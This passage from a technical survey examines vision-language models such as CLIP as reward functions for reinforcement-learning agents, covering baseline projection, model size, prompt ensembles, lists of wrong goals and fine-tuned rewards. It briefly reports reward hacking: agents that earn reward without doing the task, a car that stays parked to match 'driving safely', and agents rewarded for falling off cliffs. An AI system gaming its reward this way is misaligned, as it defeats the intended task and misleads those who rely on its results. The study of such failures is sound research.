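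Rocamonde and colleagues suggest two explanations for this result. Projection may help small CLIP models more than large ones, or its improvements may be too small to show in these agents. They lacked the resources for enough human evaluation to decide between the two. The kneeling task couldn't help decide either, because the agent already succeeded every time without projection.

The choice of baseline may also have contributed to the failures. The experiment used "a humanoid robot" for all eight poses, but the prompts for the failed poses describe a robot that is standing up and also doing something with its arms or legs. The goal adds both parts to the baseline, so projection may strengthen the reward for standing, which the robot can already do, as much as the reward for crossed arms. A more specific baseline, such as "a humanoid robot standing up", would come closer to isolating the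 arms and might have produced better results.

### The effect of model size

Changing the CLIP model had a much larger effect. Rocamonde and colleagues trained kneeling agents with four models, with two random seeds each. Agents trained with the three smaller models, RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, had a 0% success rate, while those trained with ViT-bigG-14 had a 100% success rate. The EPIC distance improved smoothly over the same range, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size.

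A smooth improvement in the reward can produce a sudden jump in success, because an agent that optimizes the reward well will kneel only when no other pose it can reach earns a higher reward. The scoring rule makes the jump sharper, since a robot that kneels for 25 of 100 steps counts as a complete failure.

Projection improved the EPIC distance most for the small models, whose agents all failed, but the study doesn't compare agents trained on those models with and without projection. If projection had given kneeling the highest reward under ViT-H-14, it could have removed the need for a much larger encoder.

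The size of the CLIP model may also affect how agents exploit the reward. Lindner and colleagues say that in preliminary experiments with smaller models, agents seemed to be reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the task. This behaviour disappeared with bigger models, and the researchers were surprised to find so little of it.

These results do not show that increasing model size fixes poor compositional sensitivity. Rocamonde and colleagues tested the effect of model size only on kneeling, which changes the robot's whole outline. The much newer SigLIP 2-Giant still scored below chance on the image test with swapped colours in rendered scenes.

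### A pole and a car

Rocamonde and colleagues also used two standard control problems in which a single number describes how close the agent is to its goal, so they could plot the reward directly. In CartPole, a cart moves to keep a pole upright. At every projection strength, the CLIP reward was highest when the pole was vertical, and projection made little difference to the curve.

The study's clearest benefit from projection was in MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill. The goal prompt was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag" and the baseline was "a car in the mountain". With the simulator's plain line drawing, the reward was highest in roughly the right place but too irregular elsewhere to guide the car there. With projection and a realistic mountain and car, the reward curve became smooth, and at high projection strengths it looked much like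 the slope of the hill.

The trained agents' results only partly matched the curves. Agents succeeded every time in CartPole and textured MountainCar for most projection strengths. Projection improved the textured curve, but no agent learned MountainCar without realistic textures, even with projection. Success at "most" strengths gives little idea of how much projection helps an agent once the textures are in place.

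CartPole normally ends an episode when the pole falls, so any positive reward would teach the agent to balance the pole, because balancing makes the episode last longer. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore removed the early endings. They describe replacing these endings with a negative reward for dropping the pole and, in MountainCar, a positive reward for reaching the goal. If the agents trained on CLIP also received those rewards, their success is weaker evidence that the CLIP reward was enough on its own.

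### Ten tasks for a robot arm

A later comparison was much less favourable. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on the plain language reward and on the projected one, using ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems that includes opening a drawer, pressing a button and inserting a peg. With five random seeds per task, each reward had 50 runs, and none produced a successful agent.

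Some of the tasks are hard for any method, but agents given only a reward of 1 for finishing the task succeeded in 37% of runs on average and learned to close the drawer every time. Agents trained with the language rewards failed even on the drawer, so those rewards seem to have led the arm away from a solution it could have found by chance.

Differences from the humanoid study's setup could explain much of this. The main encoder was LIV, a vision-language model made for robot control, rather than the large CLIP model that the kneeling agent had needed. Training lasted one million steps instead of ten million. Fu and colleagues don't mention changing the simulator's textures, which had raised the humanoid's success at kneeling from 36% to 91%. They also don't give the projection strength or the baseline prompt. They tried CLIP in place of LIV, but only in agents that also received the reward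 for finishing.

The prompts were another weakness. "Reach a goal position" doesn't specify where the goal is, so no encoder could determine from the sentence whether the arm had reached it. Other prompts, such as "Open a drawer", name an action, so the finished scene has to be inferred.

The result is good evidence that projection does not reliably work with an arbitrary encoder and simulator. Agents trained on the plain reward also scored zero in every case, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether projection helps. Projection might have improved the reward considerably without enabling any agent to finish a task.

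Fu and colleagues also traced the arm's path in two tasks to see how language rewards go wrong. In the window-closing task, the gripper went to the window but never touched the handle. In the door-opening task, it moved towards where it would be after opening the door, again without touching the handle. Both agents reproduced part of what a successful scene looks like. Subtracting the score of a neutral sentence wouldn't necessarily help, since the gripper's positions near the window and door may really look more like the goal than its starting position does.

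### Moving away from the starting image

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use the first image of the episode as the baseline instead of a neutral sentence. If s is the embedding of the current image, s₀ that of the first image and g that of the goal sentence, all of length 1, each state gets the score

Φ(s) = 0.7 s·g − 0.3 s·s₀

The second term penalises states that still look like the start. Unlike projection, this method needs no baseline prompt, but it assumes that looking different from the start is a sign of progress.

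Zhang and colleagues tested the score with CLIP ViT-B/32 on six successful episodes from five simulated robot tasks. They took images at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion and checked whether the score rose by more than 0.001 from each image to the next. It did so in 13 of 18 steps (72%), compared with an average of about 9 for coin flips. All four images were in the right order in two episodes, and the final image scored higher than the first in all six.

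That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the first image has a cosine of 1 with itself and so always receives the largest possible penalty. If the final image has a cosine of 0.95 with the first, its smaller penalty gives it an advantage of 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. It would then score higher than the first even if its match with the goal sentence were 0.015 lower, which would reduce its score by only 0.0105. The later image has the same advantage in the steps from 0% to 33%, which make up a third of the 18. Zhang and colleagues report no version without the penalty, so we can't tell how many of the 13 correct steps were due to the match with the goal sentence.

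One of their goals is almost the example of the two blocks: "The red cube is stacked on the green cube". All the images come from successful episodes, so none shows the green cube on the red one. If s₁ is an image of the right stack and s₂ an image of the wrong one, the difference between their scores is

Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₂) = 0.7 (s₁ − s₂)·g − 0.3 (s₁ − s₂)·s₀

The starting image shows the cubes apart, and there is no obvious reason for it to resemble one stack more than the other. If the second term is close to zero, the penalty doesn't change which stack scores higher. With the earlier invented scores of 0.30 for the right stack and 0.31 for the wrong one, the wrong stack still scores 0.007 higher. The cubes were also small in the image, and Zhang and colleagues found that the score changed less in this task than in tasks with large visible changes, such as opening a drawer.

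They then trained agents with the CLIP score added to a hand-written reward. A four-legged robot learned to walk to a target faster and more reliably than with the hand-written reward alone. This supports using CLIP to supplement a hand-written reward, but the hand-written reward was there to correct the CLIP score when it was wrong.

### Driving with opposite goals

Huang and colleagues' driving experiments come closer to testing a contrast between two sentences. They trained agents in the CARLA driving simulator for one million steps, with three random seeds and ViT-bigG-14, the CLIP model that had worked for kneeling. One of their comparison rewards used baseline projection, with "a car is driving safely" as the goal and "a car" as the baseline. Agents trained with this reward averaged 0.2 km/h and completed none of the test routes.

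A still image does not show speed, so a parked car on an empty road can match "a car is driving safely" as well as a moving one, and it is less likely to crash. Other rewards based only on language had the same problem. One of them, adapted from the RoboCLIP method, was essentially the plain cosine reward. Agents trained with it travelled 146 metres per test episode, compared with 36 for those trained with the projected reward, but neither group completed any routes.

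Huang and colleagues' own reward adds information about the vehicle to CLIP's scores. The difference between the scores for the positive and negative sentences sets a target speed, which is high when the scene looks clear and zero when it looks like a collision. The reward for keeping to that speed is multiplied by terms for staying in the middle of the lane, pointing along the road and not swerving.

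In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) built on this design. When the scene changes substantially, a small generative model writes a new pair of sentences, one describing the present danger and the other the ideal outcome. Their reward adds the contrast between these sentences to the vehicle terms, along with a smaller reward for actions that a predictive model expects to lead towards the ideal. They also removed parts of the reward in turn, which separates the effect of the sentences from that of the vehicle terms.

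| Reward | Vehicle terms | Average speed (km/h) | Routes completed without failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine (Huang and colleagues) | No | 0.4 | 0 |
| Projected (Huang and colleagues) | No | 0.2 | 0 |
| Positive sentence only (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | 19.4 | 75 |
| Negative sentence only (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | 19.2 | 77 |
| Both sentences (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | 19.3 | 93 |
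| Full reward (Wasif and colleagues) | Yes | 19.4 | 97 |
| Without the contrast (Wasif and colleagues) | Yes | 17.6 | 67 |
| Without the vehicle terms (Wasif and colleagues) | No | 0.6 | 0 |

The gap between 0% for projection and 93% for contrasting goals is therefore not a fair comparison of the two ideas. Wasif and colleagues' agents also stopped driving without the vehicle terms, even though they still had the contrasting sentences. Their paper lists a result for the projected reward, but its figures are identical to Huang and colleagues', so it doesn't count as a second test.

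With the vehicle terms in place, using two sentences instead of one added 16 to 18 points. This is the fairer comparison and the best evidence from trained agents that subtracting an opposite goal can help. Some of the gain could come from scaling, because the score controls the car's speed, and a difference between two scores falls in a different range from a single score.

Huang and colleagues also plotted the scores during three kinds of failure. In a rear-end collision, the positive score fell and the negative one rose, as intended. In a side collision, the positive score barely changed, but the negative one rose sharply and lowered the difference. When the car left the road, both scores fell together and the difference stayed nearly flat. Neither sentence mentions leaving the road, so this is a real case of the scattered-blocks problem, in which subtraction gives little guidance in a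 state that neither sentence describes.

Model size had a less consistent effect than it did for kneeling. In another side collision, the smallest CLIP model's score stayed near −0.02, while ViT-bigG-14's dropped to −0.14. But a better response to crashes did not consistently lead to better driving. Agents trained with the second-largest model drove at only about 2 km/h, and those trained with the smallest completed about as many routes as those trained with the largest, though at lower speeds.

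### Goals that use the same words

In nearly all these tasks, some word in the goal sentence fits the finished scene better than it fits other scenes. "Kneeling" fits a kneeling robot, "upright" fits a balanced pole and "collided" fits a crash, so an encoder that ignored word order could still give a useful reward. Even in MountainCar, where only the car's position changes between images, the word "peak" could provide much of the reward signal.

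The failed humanoid poses are the most worrying result for the two blocks. Crossed arms differ from arms hanging at the robot's sides only in their arrangement. The phrase "arms crossed" names that arrangement, yet rewards from the largest CLIP model failed to train the pose, with or without projection. The block sentences are even harder for an encoder to tell apart, because both contain exactly the same words. However, 64% success with hands on hips shows that a frozen encoder can sometimes reward a fairly subtle change in arrangement.

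None of these studies trained an agent on a goal sentence and then on the same sentence with its nouns swapped. Fu and colleagues' ten tasks included opening and closing both a drawer and a window, but each agent had only one goal, and the language rewards failed on all four tasks. The driving agents' positive and negative sentences use mostly different words, so they don't test word order either.

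Training agents to build both stacks would test whether the reward uses word order. One group would train on "a red block on a blue block" and another on "a blue block on a red block", with the same camera, textures and starting positions. If each group built the stack its sentence described, the reward would be using word order. If both groups built the same stack, the reward would be responding to the blocks or to whichever stack was easier to build. Repeating the experiment with projection, first using a neutral baseline and then the swapped sentence, would show whether either form of projection helps.

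Such a test would have to count upside-down stacks separately from other failures. A success rate of 0% could mean that the arm never learned to lift a block, or that it built the wrong stack every time. More training might fix the first problem, but in the second case it would only make the agent better at building the wrong stack.

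## Agents trained with reworded prompts and lists of wrong goals

The humanoid and driving agents mostly learned from one fixed sentence or pair of sentences. Changing the text is the easiest repair because it leaves both encoders unchanged. A reward can average over many wordings of the goal, or it can score the goal against a list of other goals.

### Averaging over many wordings

A prompt ensemble puts the goal into many templates, such as "a photo of {goal}" and "a drawing of {goal}". The text encoder turns the K results into vectors g₁ to g_K, each of length 1. Their average, ḡ, is a little shorter than 1, so the last step rescales it:

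g = ḡ / ‖ḡ‖, where ḡ = (1/K) Σₖ gₖ

This happens once, before training, so the reward costs no more to compute than with a single sentence.

In 2021, Radford and colleagues used prompt ensembles to classify images, with class names in place of goals. They reported that the prompt "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare label, and that averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5 points. They measured these gains on a task that requires naming the object in a photograph, but not knowing how several objects are arranged.

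For arrangements, a short argument shows what to expect. The divisor ‖ḡ‖ is the same for every image, so an ensemble ranks images by their average cosine over the templates. Let x₁ be an image of the right stack of blocks and x₂ an image of the wrong one. The right stack's lead under template k is

(x₁ − x₂)·gₖ = D + eₖ

where D is the lead common to all the wordings and eₖ is peculiar to one template. Averaging leaves D alone and shrinks the rest. If the eₖ are independent with standard deviation σ, their average has standard deviation σ/√K.

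If D is 0.01, σ is 0.02 and the eₖ follow a normal distribution, a single template ranks the right stack first 69% of the time, and the average of 80 templates does so almost always. If D is −0.01 instead, a single template does so 31% of the time and the average almost never does. Averaging also cannot correct the ranking when every template favours the wrong stack.

Averaging also can't separate two sentences that are close together in every wording. If the goal and its noun-swapped version have a cosine of 0.99 in each template, their embeddings are 0.14 apart, and the two averages can't be further apart than that. Rescaling the averages to unit length increases the distance by only about 5% if each sentence's embeddings in different templates have a cosine of 0.9 with one another.

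Averaging over reworded prompts removes some effects of wording. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, CLIP gave one image a score of 0.236 with "brown grass" and 0.249 with "chestnut grass", both of which were true, and 0.240 with the false "blue grass". Changing "brown" to "chestnut" therefore raised the score about three times as much as changing it to "blue".

The weakness on relations seems to occur whatever the wording. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* compares caption styles. In one set of naturally worded captions, CLIP's text vector kept 87% of the colour signal available from the words and 15% of the spatial-relation signal. In template captions, it kept 81% and 18%, respectively.

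The closest test of an ensemble on composition is in *Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan, Berry and colleagues, 2022). It used nine rewriting methods to make variants of each Winoground caption, then blended the caption's own score with the mean or the maximum of its variants' scores. CLIP's group score rose from 9.50% to 9.75%, which is one more example out of 400. The experiment is only indirect evidence about averaging, because the search over settings selected the maximum rather than the mean for CLIP. Some variants also changed the caption's meaning, for instance by turning a cat into a lion.

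A much larger search for better wording also mostly failed. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) used photographs of two objects, one to the left or right of the other. On the image test, the best of 22 phrasings, chosen on one part of the data and tested on the rest, was right 48% to 56% of the time across ten encoders, where guessing gives 50%. A search through a million captions left nine encoders near chance but found wording for the tenth that was right about 68% of the time.

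They didn't average the wordings, but averaging phrasings that score at chance would probably help little. However, when they allowed any vector in the space that ordinary captions mostly occupy, the best one ranked 69% to 97% of the pairs correctly. Averaging is unlikely to find that vector because it can only add the sentences' vectors together, and the best one may require subtracting some.

### A reward from competing goals

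A list of wrong goals does subtract. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, a study from Google DeepMind, turned cosine scores into a yes-or-no reward this way. If x is the image embedding, g the goal's embedding and n₁, n₂ and so on those of the wrong goals, the first step is a softmax:

p = exp(x·g/τ) / [ exp(x·g/τ) + Σⱼ exp(x·nⱼ/τ) ]

This treats the sentences as the only possible descriptions of the image, and p is the goal's share of the probability. The temperature τ has the same role as in CLIP's loss. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends as soon as the agent receives a reward of 1.

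Baumli and colleagues drew the wrong goals at random from the other tasks in the same environment. They kept the list fixed throughout training, because redrawing it would have caused the same state to be rewarded at one moment and not at another.

Because a reward ends the episode, the agent can get at most one per episode and gains nothing by staying in a wrong state. But it has an incentive to reach any state above the threshold as quickly as possible. If the wrong stack passes the threshold and is easier to build, the agent will build it, even if the right stack has a higher p.

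### Playhouse and Android

The agents trained in two environments. The first, Playhouse, is a simulated home with procedurally generated rooms, which the agent sees in first person. Its tasks were to find an object, to lift one, and to pick one up and place it near another. The second was an emulated Android device, which the agent operated by touching and swiping. One set of tasks was to open any of ten common apps, such as Gmail or Calculator, and a harder set added fifty less familiar apps.

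Baumli and colleagues trained a single agent on many goals at once and tested it on goals held out of training. They kept the encoders frozen and never gave the agent the true reward. In every family of tasks, the true reward rose along with the model's reward. The model made systematic errors, so the two rewards didn't match, but they saw no reward hacking within the training budget. Longer training might have produced it.

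Baumli and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the rewards on a fixed set of recorded Playhouse episodes. Precision is the share of rewarded images that met the goal, and recall is the share of successful images that received a reward. Both improved as the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and agents trained with rewards from the larger models also earned more true reward. The kneeling task, by contrast, had succeeded only with the largest model.

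Wording mattered too. The study compared four templates for the app tasks:

| Template | Describes |
|---|---|
| "Open [TASK]" | An action |
| "Open the [TASK] app" | An action |
| "Screenshot of [TASK]" | A finished state |
| "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" | A finished state, with its setting |

More descriptive and specific templates produced better agents. Baumli and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training captions describe what a picture shows, so an action verb such as "open" helps less than a description of success. The study tested the templates one at a time, so it supports choosing a good wording but doesn't show whether averaging several templates in an ensemble would help.

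More description doesn't always help. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 22 contrastive models on pairs of images that differ by a single edit, with captions of three lengths. Adding details of the surrounding scene lowered most models' group scores by 2 to 3 points. One of the strongest, a large SigLIP 2, fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. The two results are compatible because "on Android" specifies the kind of picture, while a sentence about the rest of the scene reduces the influence of the few words that distinguish the right image from the wrong one.

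### From one wrong goal to several

With a single wrong goal n, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(x·g/τ) gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x·g − x·n)/τ))

This rises steadily with x·g − x·n, so it ranks states exactly as the difference of two cosines does, at any temperature. The driving reward of Huang and colleagues with equal weights gives the same ranking, before clipping. If n is the goal with its nouns swapped, this is the swapped-caption baseline again, with a threshold added. The reward is 1 when

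x·g − x·n > τ log( β / (1 − β) )

With τ = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the goal has to lead by 0.022.

For a longer list, a soft maximum over all the wrong goals, τ log Σⱼ exp(x·nⱼ/τ), replaces x·n. At a low temperature, the wrong goal that best matches the image dominates this term. That gives a list an advantage over a single contrast, as the invented block scores show. Blocks lying apart scored 0.27 with the goal and 0.25 with the swapped goal, so the difference between the two sentences favoured them over the correct stack. Now add the sentence "two blocks lying apart", and suppose it scores 0.27 with the right stack, 0.28 with the wrong stack and 0.29 with the separate blocks. With τ = 0.01, the goal's probability is:

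| Image | List: swapped goal | List: blocks apart | List: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red on blue (right) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Blue on red (wrong) | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Blocks apart | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Only the list with both sentences lets a threshold of 0.5 reward the right stack alone.

Unrelated entries have almost no effect. A hundred sentences about other objects, each scoring 0.15 with both stacks, would leave p above 0.999 for both, for the same reason that unrelated captions have little effect on CLIP's training. An ensemble can supply the vector for each entry, but the rescaling step matters here because without it, a goal whose templates agree closely would have a longer average vector than the others and so score higher with every image.

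A wrong goal can also serve as the whole reward. *LORD* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated car on 1 minus the cosine with "White car collides with a blue car." In the heaviest traffic, this car avoided collisions in 11 of 17 tests (64.71%), compared with 5 of 17 (29.41%) for a car trained on "White car drives safely." However, a car that received the same constant reward at every step succeeded in 9 of 17, and it matched the wrong-goal reward in both lighter traffic settings. One minus a cosine is positive almost everywhere, so much of the wrong-goal reward's benefit may come from rewarding the car for continuing without a crash.

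### Which wrong goals belong on the list

Drawing wrong goals from other tasks mostly tests whether the model recognises objects. In Playhouse, another lifting goal would usually name another object, and on Android each wrong goal names another app. Even two placing goals with the same words in a different order would be a poor test, because putting a cup near a book and putting the book near the cup end in much the same picture. The agents' success therefore provides little evidence about the two stacks.

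Delisle and Perona's results show how much the choice of wrong goals matters. When an edit gave one object a new colour, the 22 models had group scores of 17% to 52%. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of them scored 5.8% or less, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. If the correct goal were "a red block on a blue block", "a green block on a blue block" would be easy to reject and "a blue block on a red block" would be hard.

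Delisle and Perona conclude from the low scores that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment. But nearly identical captions can also push the group score below chance, and subtracting the swapped caption's score may still rank the images correctly. How often it would do so for CLIP, going by the pairing totals of Zhu and colleagues, depends heavily on the relation (guessing gives 50%):

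| Difference between the captions | Images ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Colours exchanged (ColorSwap) | 77.7 |
| Same words reordered (Winoground) | 60.0 |
| "On" and "under" | 78.6 |
| "Left" and "right", two sets | 40.8 and 55.9 |
| "In front" and "behind" | 47.1 |

The figure for "on" and "under" probably overstates performance on the blocks. An object under a table looks very different from one on top of it, while both block sentences contain the word "on".

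A correct ranking also doesn't guarantee a correct yes-or-no reward. Delisle and Perona note that the same small CLIP model picked the right caption for 92.2% of the photographs showing "on", but for only 22.3% of those showing "under". A constant preference like this one for "on" still affects a reward that compares a single image with a fixed threshold, so each goal would need its own threshold, set on labelled images of both arrangements.

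A list of wrong goals can't help if the image embedding doesn't record how the objects are arranged. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two cut-out objects on a plain background and moved one around the other. On nine of the ten encoders, classifiers could tell from the pooled vector whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but were near chance at telling which object was in which position. The image patches still contained this information before pooling. Recomputing the layout from those patches, without any training, raised accuracy on left and right in a large photograph collection from 51–53% to 81–96%. The pasted scenes look more like a simulator's images than ordinary photographs do, so the near-chance result is discouraging for a reward that uses only the pooled vector.

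One could test a noun-swapped entry by training two groups of agents to put a red block on a blue block. Both groups would use the same list of wrong goals, except that one group's list would also include "a blue block on a red block". Before training, one could score labelled images of both stacks and of separate blocks to see how often each list rewards the wrong stack.

If the embeddings separate the stacks, the extra sentence should lead to fewer upside-down stacks without reducing the number of correct ones. If they don't, the goal and its swapped version will score about the same on both stacks, and p will stay near or below 0.5. With a higher threshold, neither stack would then be rewarded. The agent wouldn't learn the task, but it would no longer be rewarded for building the wrong stack, and a complete lack of rewards is easier to notice in a log than frequent false ones.

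## Agents trained on fine-tuned rewards

A frozen encoder has usually been trained on few images like those from the simulator or robot it has to score. Fine-tuning on task data can fix that. One of the two main methods is to collect images from the agent's own attempts and train the reward to score successful attempts higher. This has produced much better agents, but it requires a separate way to determine when the agent has really succeeded. The other method is to continue CLIP's contrastive training on images paired with instructions, with altered pairs as hard negatives. In the most direct test of this method, agents did no better with the tuned reward than with no language reward, and usually did worse.

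### Ranking the agent's own images

Fu and colleagues' robot arm had learned nothing from the plain or projected score alone, so they designed a method called FuRL to repair the score. They freeze both encoders and train only a small two-layer network, called a head, on top of each one. The new score is the cosine between the outputs of the two heads. The agent receives 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, plus 0.05 times this cosine at every step.

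Let r(o) be the cosine for an image o, and let o⁺ come from a successful attempt and o⁻ from a failed one. The heads learn from a ranking loss with a margin δ:

loss = max(0, r(o⁻) − r(o⁺) + δ)

In the earlier example, the invented scores were 0.30 for the correct stack, red on blue, and 0.31 for blue on red. With a margin of 0.05, the loss is 0.31 − 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.06. Training raises the first score and lowers the second until the correct stack leads by 0.05, for example at 0.33 against 0.28. The loss is then 0, and the pair no longer affects training.

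This loss compares two images under one sentence, so it trains directly for the image test, unlike hard-negative captions. The failed images come from the agent's own mistakes. If the reward wrongly favours the upside-down stack, the agent will tend to build it, images of it will enter the training data, and the loss will lower their scores.

A second term applies the same formula to two images from one successful attempt, with the later image as o⁺. Before the first success, a third term ranks failed images by how close their embeddings are to that of a picture of the finished task. This ranking is only a rough guide, since an upside-down stack may look much like the picture.

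The labels are also crude, because every image from a successful attempt counts as a success, including the first ones, in which the blocks still lie apart. The loss can therefore lower the reward for an image from a failed but nearly finished attempt below the reward for an image of untouched blocks.

The first two terms can't be used until the arm has succeeded once, and a misleading score may prevent that. Fu and colleagues therefore trained a second agent on the task reward alone and had the two agents take turns controlling the arm within an episode. This arrangement, called relay, ends once the agents have collected 2,500 images from successful attempts.

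They tested FuRL on the same ten Meta-World tasks. In the table, "untuned" means the agent received the task reward and the score from LIV, the robot-control model, without any tuning.

| Task (% success) | Task reward only | Untuned | Untuned, with relay | FuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Open a door | 50 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Close a drawer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
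| Open a drawer | 20 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Insert a peg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick and place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Reach | 60 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Close a window | 60 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Open a window | 80 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Average | 37 | 28 | 54 | 76 |

Adding the untuned score made the average success rate worse than with the task reward alone. FuRL raised the average from 28% to 76%. Relay accounts for 26 of those 48 points and tuning for the other 22, 6 of which depend on having a picture of the finished task. When the goal moved to a new position in every attempt, the gain from tuning shrank to about 7 points, from 57.4% with relay alone to 64.6%.

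The method also works with CLIP in place of LIV, raising the average from 38% to 70%. Fu and colleagues also tested LIV with randomly initialized, untrained heads. These agents succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 28% for agents using LIV's own score, so LIV's pretrained matching of sentences to images contributed very little.

The two rows of zeros are the most relevant to block stacking, which also requires picking something up and placing it. Fu and colleagues explain that both tasks require the arm to grasp an object and then move it to a target, which is very hard to discover when only the finished task earns a reward. The main ranking loss can't be used without a success.

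FuRL also doesn't have to interpret the instruction. Each pair of heads serves one task, so the text encoder's output stays fixed during training and the text head only has to produce one useful vector. It could learn a similar vector from a nonsense sentence. If the simulator reports success only when the red block is on the blue one, FuRL can learn to prefer that stack, but it learns which block belongs on top from the simulator. Tuning a reward for "a red block on a blue block" therefore doesn't teach it how to score "a blue block on a red block". Fu and colleagues leave joint training on several tasks and more complex compositional instructions to future work.

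Outside a simulator, there may be no automatic success signal. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human judgements of which of two short clips is better. It also adds small trainable layers to a frozen LIV model. The tuned score labels most pairs of clips, and people label some of the pairs on which it seems unreliable. On five Meta-World tasks, agents trained this way with 1,000 human labels did as well as agents trained with 2,000 using PEBBLE, an established method.

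Another loss trains the image layers to predict which action led from one image to the next. Without it, success rose at first and then fell as the agent improved and began to visit states unlike those people had judged.

Ghosh and colleagues also reused layers tuned on closing a window to train an agent to open one. The new agent needed only 500 labels to match PEBBLE with 2,000. This transfer is promising because the two goals are opposites and involve the same object. But people still supplied labels for the new goal, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have told "open" from "close" without them.

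### Tuning on images paired with text

The second route stays closer to CLIP's original training. An early example is MineCLIP (2022). Its developers trained it on YouTube videos of Minecraft and their transcripts, then used it to score short clips of an agent's play against a description of the task.

In *CLIP-RLDrive*, Doroudian and Taghavifar (2024) used far less data. They wrote one-sentence instructions for 500 images of a simulated road junction without traffic lights, and tuned only the upper part of CLIP on these pairs. At each step, the tuned model selects slowing down, keeping the same speed or speeding up, and the car gets a bonus if it takes that action.

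The same bonus had opposite effects on two standard learning algorithms. With one other vehicle on the road, the success rate rose from 70% to 96% for cars trained with DQN but fell from 78% to 38% for cars trained with PPO. The PPO cars often ran out of time before completing the turn. Doroudian and Taghavifar didn't train a car with untuned CLIP, so it's unclear how much fine-tuning on the 500 pairs contributed to either result.

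### Hard negatives in an agent's reward

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* comes closest to testing hard negatives in an agent's reward. The researchers used three games. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. In the Minigrid task, the agent moves through a grid of rooms and must touch several objects in a given order. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari platform game in which rewards are rare.

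The agent follows a list of instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder". At each step, it earns the cosine similarity between the current instruction and its recent play, in addition to the game's own reward. Once it has earned 2 points for an instruction, it moves on to the next. False rewards therefore reinforce the wrong behaviour and also mark the instruction as done.

The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on pairs of expert play and matching instructions, with 80,000 pairs for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. They used altered versions of these pairs as hard negatives. This produced two reward models. Pixl2R scores only the latest image, while ELLM- scores a stretch of play.

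They then altered matching pairs to see whether the scores would fall. One test reversed the images in a clip, and another added "do not" to the instruction. In the remaining tests, they joined two clips and their two instructions, then swapped the order on one side or cut half of it. The scores stayed high in every case, although the training had included similar alterations. A high score is arguably correct when the joined clip shows two completed tasks and the instruction mentions only the first.

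Both models nevertheless looked excellent on held-out Crafter data, where only about 2% of the pairs they accepted were wrong (a precision of about 0.98). Precision was lower on Montezuma's Revenge (0.83 and 0.88) and Minigrid (0.70 and 0.73). The Crafter figures are a little suspect, however. The paper reports an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.854 for ELLM-, but a precision of 0.985 and a recall of 0.970 should give 0.977.

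Even a true precision of 0.98 can be misleading, because precision depends on what share of the pairs match. Suppose a model accepts 97% of matching pairs and 1% of the others. If half the test pairs match, 99% of those it accepts are correct. But an agent may complete its current instruction in only one step out of a thousand. The same model would then give 0.97 correct rewards and 9.99 false ones per thousand steps, so only 9% of its rewards would be correct. The researchers give another reason for the gap between the test and the game: agents reach situations unlike anything in the expert data.

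The scores in the table combine the success rates on all the instructions and can only be meaningfully compared within a column. The curiosity bonus, from a method called DEIR, rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and doesn't use language.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
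| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and curiosity | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Averaged over the games, agents with the tuned language rewards scored 49% (Pixl2R) and 41% (ELLM-) below the curiosity-driven agent. The agent with no extra reward scored 28% below it, so the tuned rewards did worse than no extra reward. Adding Pixl2R's reward to curiosity cut the Minigrid score from 55.5 to 17.3. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received language rewards even for falling off cliffs.

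The Crafter result overstates the problem because, as the researchers found, their fixed list of instructions hindered agents there by making no allowance for events such as a zombie attack. Even a perfect judge of whether the agent had followed the list could have lowered its score. The MiniGrid result is harder to discount because the task there is to follow the instructions, although MiniGrid's abstract shapes are unlike CLIP's original training images. Untuned CLIP also did badly in MiniGrid. *ARM-FM* (2025) reports that agents trained there with baseline projection, using a description of failure as the baseline, made no progress on any task.

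Hard negatives were not enough in these results, and it is unclear whether they helped, because every reported run used them and there was no comparison with ordinary tuning. Most of the alterations also test the order of events, such as whether someone picked up the tool before fixing the machine, rather than spatial relations, such as which of two blocks is on top. Pixl2R processes only one image at a time, so it could not learn the order of earlier events from any amount of training.

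### Why false rewards do more harm than missed ones

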